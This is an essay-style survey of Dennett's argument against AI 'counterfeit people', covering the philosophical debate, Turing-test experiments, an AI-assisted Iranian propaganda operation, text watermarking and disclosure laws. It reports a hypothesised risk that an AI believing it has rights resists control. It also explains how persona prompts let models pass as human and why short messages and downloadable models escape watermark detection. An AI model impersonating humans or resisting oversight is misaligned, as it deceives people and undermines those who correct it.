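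Danaher's suspicion doesn't weaken Dennett's argument. The equalising effect comes from AI that helps people write, program or answer customers, which it can do without pretending to be a person. Dennett's law would allow such tools as long as they disclosed that they were AI. Danaher also grants that people can still use the technology to manipulate and exploit others, whatever its critics fear losing.

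If the comparison with money fails, all six steps of the argument remain, because none of them refers to money. The case for very harsh punishment becomes weaker, since Dennett offered little support for it beyond the precedent of counterfeiting. The proposal to watermark AI output does not depend on why kings hanged forgers, but it would mark the fakes, whereas the EURion pattern marks genuine banknotes. A missing mark makes a banknote look suspicious, but it would make an AI's message look like an ordinary message from a person.

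Dennett's earlier philosophy supports the claim about trust better than the history of coinage does. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he argued that talking to someone is a kind of cooperative manipulation. The speaker tries to get the listener to believe something, and this works only if the listener has good reason to trust the speaker. Liars depend on most people telling the truth. If counterfeit people became common enough, listeners would no longer have good reason to trust speakers, and honest speakers would suffer along with liars.

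### Whether Dennett contradicted himself

Many philosophers who read the essay noticed an apparent contradiction. Dennett had said for decades that anything reliably predictable as a believer is a believer. If treating a chatbot as a believer reliably predicts its behavior, it is hard to see what makes it fake. A commenter at Daily Nous imagined a reader of Dennett telling him that treating counterfeit people as real is useful, and thought Dennett had not left himself "much principled ground to stand on".

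Dennett never said that every believer is a person. In 1976 he listed six conditions of personhood. The first three are that a person is rational, that it has beliefs and other mental states, and that others take a certain attitude towards it. These amount to being predictable from the intentional stance, and Dennett allowed that dogs, chess computers and even a potted ivy meet them to some degree. The other three are that a person can take the same attitude towards others, can communicate in language, and is conscious in a special way that includes self-consciousness.

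For this last condition, Dennett drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Many animals want things, but a person can also want to have different desires. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish he did not. Frankfurt called creatures without such wishes "wantons", and he included all nonhuman animals and small children among them. Dennett defended the phrase "counterfeit people" on the grounds that language models lack these higher-order desires.

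That defence applies to current systems and might not hold for later ones. Dennett's test requires more than producing a sentence about wishing to be more patient, which any chatbot can do. A person has to act on the wish by reasoning with himself, as he would with somebody else, and changing the desire by taking a pill would not count. When a company retrains a model to be more patient, that looks more like taking the pill. If an AI system argued itself out of its own bad habits over several months, it would be harder to deny that it met the test.

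David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, added in the discussion at Daily Nous that having beliefs is a matter of degree. He said the intentional stance works extremely well on humans and hardly at all on thermostats. It helped a little with ChatGPT in 2023, but "it gives out pretty quickly". He also pointed out that, on Dennett's theory, the stance could work equally well on two systems even if only one were conscious. Shevlin similarly thinks that it may be right to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a limited, graded way, and he leaves aside whether they are conscious.

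Another version of the charge concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings exactly like humans except that they are not conscious. Dennett had always called the idea absurd, yet counterfeit people sound a lot like zombies. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* describes giving both of Dennett's positions to the chatbot Claude 2, which concluded that his arguments against zombies refuted his stance on AI. After corresponding with Dennett, its author thought his view was subtler and left room for things that are conscious but are not persons. Zombies are also supposed to match humans in every observable way, which no chatbot of 2023 came close to doing.

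Dennett was partly to blame for the confusion. In the *Atlantic* essay he wrote as if treating something as a person were the same as taking the intentional stance towards it, although he had carefully separated the two in 1976. Schliesser repairs the argument by saying that people who take the stance towards something tend to go on to treat it as a person. That further step is the mistake, and companies can design systems that encourage it.

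Dennett did not rule out artificial people. He wrote in 1976 that dignity does not depend on "having been born of woman or born at all". Dennett (1994), in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, went further and attacked what he called "origin chauvinism", the belief that a thing's origin alone can make it better or worse. He argued that a perfect imitation of a fine wine is as good as the original, though it is counterfeit, and that the same reasoning applies to people. An atom-for-atom copy of you, "an artefactual counterfeit of you", would be as genuine a person as anyone, even if it had no right to your house.

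When he wrote this, Dennett was helping a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn through a long artificial infancy. Its designers planned to make it want to keep its "mother's" face in view, and several graduate students were candidates for that role. Dennett thought that things could matter to Cog. He reported that members of the team, who had installed three large red emergency buttons, were already wondering what obligations they might come to have toward it.

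By 2019 Dennett thought people should not try to make artificial persons, though he still believed it was possible in principle. One of his reasons was that such persons could not make credible promises. A robot with a backup has little to fear from prison or being taken apart, so nobody could hold it to a contract. The word "counterfeit" therefore applies to systems that lack what persons have, not to everything artificial. An artificial person that claimed to be human would be a real person but also an impostor.

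Dennett also said that any threshold for personhood must be arbitrary. This would not be a problem for a criminal law against counterfeit people, because a prosecutor would only have to show that an AI system had passed for a human being, which is much simpler. Danaher likewise thinks that much of Dennett's worry does not depend on the dispute about the intentional stance, because even if AI people were just like human people, it would be dangerous for a few powerful actors to command armies of them.

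### Fraud, democracy and surveillance

Some critics doubt that AI adds much to the problem. A commenter on Schliesser's post observed that human fraudsters already trick lonely people on dating apps, and that human journalists already lie about politics. He saw AI as making fraud only slightly more efficient. Another pointed out that a fake person who arranges a date won't turn up, and that a fake parent can't attend a school board meeting. (A third replied that many school boards had met over Zoom during the pandemic.)

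The harms Dennett describes are old, but "slightly more efficient" looks like an underestimate of what AI adds. A government that wants ten thousand human trolls has to recruit and pay them, and some of them may reveal the operation. AI removes most of that expense and risk. Danaher's more damaging objection is that AI can threaten freedom without resembling a person. A feed that selects which news people see can manipulate them without pretending to be anyone, and Dennett's law would not cover it.

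Schliesser rejects the premise about democracy. He thinks informed consent is an ideal that large societies have probably never met. In his view, parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know, and powerful people were already controlling the public's attention a century ago. The commenter who was unimpressed by AI fraud disagreed with him here, arguing that democracy needs some minimum of informed voters even if nobody is ever fully informed.

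The historian Yuval Noah Harari provides a premise that is easier to defend. His essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, first published in *The Economist* in April 2023, describes democracy as a conversation. Harari argued that people discussing abortion or Ukraine online may be arguing with a bot they cannot persuade, while it refines its messages to persuade them. He also feared that AI would win people over through fake intimacy, and took Lemoine's willingness to risk his job for a chatbot as a warning. The first regulation he proposed would require AI to disclose that it is AI, a demand Dennett adopted.

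Harari's version requires voters to know only that they are talking to each other. It also answers Schliesser's point about institutions, because a party or an interest group can speak for its members only if it can tell which of them are real.

Schliesser wants laws against deceptive AI, but he fears overreaction more. He thinks a society frightened of fakes might build a surveillance system to catch them, and lose more freedom to the system than it would have lost to the fakes. Dennett's own proposal shows how this could happen. For a phone to interrupt a fake message, its software has to examine every message, real or fake, and a government could later tell manufacturers to look for something else. Schliesser prefers careful laws drafted with expert advice, and notes that people already use passwords, identity cards and two-factor verification to cope with impostors.

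### Suleyman and Anthropic

Since Dennett's death in 2024, the argument has shifted from AI that hides what it is to AI that seems conscious while being open about being AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, is the most prominent opponent of building such systems. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that companies must build AI "for people; not to be a person". In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Suleyman asks for AI that always presents itself as AI and avoids claiming feelings such as shame or jealousy. The second request goes beyond disclosure and comes close to making Dennett's "mark of shame" a design rule.

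Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes a different approach. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. The constitution says that Anthropic is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the possibility is serious enough to call for caution. In October 2026, Business Standard reported that the company was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but only in extreme cases.

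In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) replied to the constitution that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He argued that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may have rights, and that a system that believes this may be impossible to control. *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Suleyman does share Anthropic's concern with managing AI safely. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he had renewed the criticism by December.

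Dennett would have agreed with part of each side's position. Like Suleyman, he wanted tools without feelings or rights. But he never thought that being a machine rules out being conscious, and in 1994 he put most of the burden of proof on people who deny that anything matters to a robot like Cog. Neither company's approach would break the disclosure law he proposed, as long as the company disclosed that its systems were AI.

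*Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman has since said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. His design rule would make such evidence harder to get, because a model trained never to claim feelings will not report any. Anthropic has a similar problem, since a model trained on a document that calls its consciousness uncertain will probably call it uncertain too. Dennett expected that Cog, if it learned to hold a real conversation, could rival its designers as a source of knowledge about what it was feeling. But Cog was supposed to learn language from experience, without being trained on what to say about itself.

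## Whether people can tell, and whether marks and laws can work

### Strangers, friends and voices

Before Dennett wrote about counterfeit people, he took part in an experiment with an AI imitation of himself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and three colleagues further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They called the result DigiDan, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and DigiDan answered each four times.

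In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser asked people to pick Dennett's answer out of five options. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, below the 80% the researchers had expected, and readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants did little better than guessing. Schwitzgebel thinks that on one question the language model, DigiDan, arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did.

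A short answer is easier to fake than a conversation, because a suspicious person can ask follow-up questions in a conversation. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen therefore ran the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participants were 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who played about a thousand games.

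Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as the people it competed against, at 56%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, managed only 23%, which suggests that the interrogators were trying. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds 396 fifteen-minute games. Even with the extra time, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games.

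GPT-4.5 needed help to do this well. Jones and Bergen had instructed it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of the time. The company builds the model, but a page of instructions can turn it from a poor fake into an excellent one. Any user can write those instructions, and users often do, which complicates Dennett's plan to punish the makers of counterfeit people.

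Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and few tested knowledge or reasoning. Ignorance was one of the better clues that they were talking to a human, since people expect an AI to know things. Participants who knew more about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better at spotting them. That fits Dennett's remark that even experts can hardly resist a fluent talker, though Jones and Bergen did not recruit AI experts or pay participants for correct answers. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model also passed in Finland, where it might be expected to struggle with the language and local references. Some judges with strong inside knowledge went wrong because their idea of what AI could do was out of date.

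Friends are probably harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the system and an unnamed rival. When the rival was the real author, they identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the rival was a friend pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, both results could easily be luck. The paper also describes an earlier test in which imitations of a particular person fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances.

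Voices were also less convincing, at least in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played short recorded conversations to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners took the nine voice systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers and 70% for real Chinese speakers. The systems followed the conversation well but stressed the wrong words and seldom hesitated. Experience did help here, with the listeners most familiar with AI right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. The researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the voices of late 2026.

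Dennett also worried about fake crowds. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that participants could identify a real group discussion 61% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-4o and Llama 3, both now old models. So Dennett was right that AI can pass for human in written messages from strangers. A person who wants company or has no reason to be suspicious is presumably easier to fool than an interrogator looking for a machine.

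### What happens to trust

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. The advice is sensible, but if everyone follows it, people will also believe honest strangers less. Dennett feared this as much as he feared that people would be deceived by counterfeit people.

A German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, let researchers measure how its readers reacted to such a warning. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. Half had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and averaged only 28% correct. The others had to say where news photographs came from, which was much easier. The AI quiz made readers considerably more worried about misinformation. It also lowered their trust in every news source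 the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche*, but only very slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations (the paper's abstract gives 0.1).

But among the readers who had just learned how easily pictures could fool them, daily visits to the newspaper's website rose by 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions than in the other group. The researchers' explanation is that readers can trust a good newspaper slightly less than before and still need it more, because the trustworthiness of everything else has fallen further.

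This is evidence against Dennett's expectation that frightened citizens would stop paying attention, but the participants were unusual. About 94% already subscribed to a serious newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers visited no more than before. People without a newspaper to rely on may react differently. The effect on worry may also not last, since a separate survey in February 2026 did not find it.

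*Echoes of Doubt*, which reports a Canadian experiment with 897 adults, gives Dennett more support. People who watched short videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art were then more likely to call news false, whether or not it was, but no better at telling false news from true. Schliesser, who feared overreaction to fakes more than the fakes themselves, could cite the same result, because participants became more suspicious after watching a video about AI, not after meeting a counterfeit person.

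Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend." *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order may claim that somebody cloned his voice, and the claim can help him even if the judges eventually reject it.

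Something similar happened in Sudan's civil war, where supporters of the army spread the story that Hmedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any video of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey in which 378 people had seen a video of him from after his supposed death. Only 52.6% of them believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Some of the doubt would have existed without AI, since other stories said that the man in the videos was a twin or a robot. But many Sudanese wanted Hmedti dead, and AI gave them a plausible reason to go on believing that he was.

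### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had closed the accounts of an Iranian propaganda operation it named "Bogus Bylines". The operators had invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches.

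They also had ChatGPT write batches of comments for social media, in English and Persian. This was the cheap mass production that Dennett feared, but the comments largely failed, drawing few likes, views or replies. The articles were more likely to reach readers because editors chose to run them, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. It is not known how many readers believed the articles. A fake person seems to need somebody with a real audience to vouch for him, so the articles editors publish are a better place to look for counterfeits than comment sections.

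OpenAI said this operation and a Russian one it exposed at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russians, for example, had hired local researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Both cases support the critics who thought AI made old frauds somewhat more efficient. But these are only the operations OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might look different.

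### Why banknotes are easier to mark

The EURion rings that make copiers refuse a banknote come in groups of five, repeated across the note. The copier's software detects the rings by their size and arrangement, so it doesn't have to identify the banknote itself. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed the pattern in 2002 and named it after the euro and the constellation Orion.

The European Central Bank reported that about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes were withdrawn in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. That rate is very low, though it leaves out undetected fakes, and the rings are only part of the reason for it. Holograms, special paper and police work also help. A few central banks issue all the genuine notes, and fairly few companies make the copiers, so they can agree on a mark and build it in.

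Text has no background on which to print rings. Instead, a company can hide a mark in the choice of words. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret rule sorts the possible next words into two groups each time the model is about to write one, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured group. A reader notices nothing. A detector that knows the rule counts how many words come from the favoured groups. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary writing should contain about half favoured words, and the detector can measure how surprising the actual count is:

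z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here *n* is the number of words, *k* is the number of favoured ones, and a higher *z* means that chance is a less likely explanation. Suppose that 70% of the words are favoured. In a text of 200 words, *z* is about 5.7, and unmarked writing would reach that by luck less than once in ten million texts. In a comment of 20 words, *z* is only 1.8. About 6% of comments by real people would score as high, so a website with a million human comments would accuse nearly 60,000 of them. The short, cheap messages that a troll farm posts are therefore the hardest to identify. (Real systems count word fragments, but the arithmetic is the same.)

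Some text, such as a date or a quotation, leaves little room for a mark at any length because it has only one correct wording. Pictures and recordings are easier to mark, since a program can change thousands of points slightly without anyone noticing. Even so, a draft code of practice that the European Commission published in December 2025 calls for companies to combine several techniques, on the grounds that no single one is good enough.

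Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate to watermark text. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. In a survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text and a rival did not. A law requiring every company to watermark text would remove that worry.

Marking would do less about downloadable models. Whoever downloads a model also runs the software that adds the mark, so the mark depends on the cooperation of the person it is meant to expose. Central banks avoid this problem with money because they keep control of the printing presses.

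One way around this is to mark people instead, as central banks mark genuine notes. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed that a trusted issuer, such as a government office, check that each applicant is a real person and give nobody more than one credential. Cryptography would let holders prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their names, and would prevent different websites from linking their records of the same person.

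A credential would not prove that a person wrote any particular message, because its holder could still let a chatbot write under it. But it would limit the number of fake people, since somebody who wanted ten thousand fake citizens would have to find ten thousand people willing to lend their credentials. That would restore much of the expense and risk that AI removed. However, the issuers would gain power over who may speak online, and people without documents might lose access, so Schliesser's worry about surveillance applies here too.

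### What legislators have done

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to Dennett's demand for disclosure. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must also mark it so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but legislators later gave generators already on the market a few more months to begin marking their output.

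California has several narrower laws. A 2018 law, SB 1001, forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable user could take one for a human, its operator must tell users that it is AI, and must remind those known to be children of this at least every three hours. A third law, SB 942, requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026.

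China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in the files. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI. The drafts required services to tell users they were talking to a machine, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

| | Disclosure | Marking | Ban on making | Ban on passing on | Penalty | Strict liability |
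|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's demands | Always | All output | Yes | Yes | Long prison terms, billions in restitution | Yes, for any misuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | Audio, images, video, text | No | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not in the Act |
| California SB 1001 and SB 243 | For bots that deceive buyers or voters, and companions that could pass for human | No | No | No | Under SB 243, injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | No |
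| California SB 942, as amended | Visible label optional for the user | Images, video, audio | No | From 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that do not mark | $5,000 per violation | No |
| China's labelling rules | Visible labels | Hidden labels in files | No | No, but nobody may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for it | Under existing laws | No |
| China's draft on humanlike AI | Yes, with reminders | Under the labelling rules | Only of some designs | No | Under existing laws | No |

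None of these laws makes it a crime to build an AI system that can pass for human. The Chinese draft goes furthest towards the disgrace Dennett wanted for humanlike design, because it barred companies from aiming to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. California's rule for hosting sites comes closest to a ban on "passing along" and deals directly with downloadable models, but a site outside California's reach could still offer them.

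Europe has introduced strict liability for software through product law. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by software will still have to show that it was defective, and a chatbot may have no defect if a swindler uses it exactly as it was designed to work. Dennett wanted companies to pay in that case too.

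Most of these laws would not have covered the seven Iranian journalists. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and somebody takes editorial responsibility for, and the outlets had editors. California's bot law covers accounts that run almost entirely without a person, but people ran these. Even Dennett's ban might not have applied, because the deception lay in the invented names and biographies, which propagandists could have written without AI.
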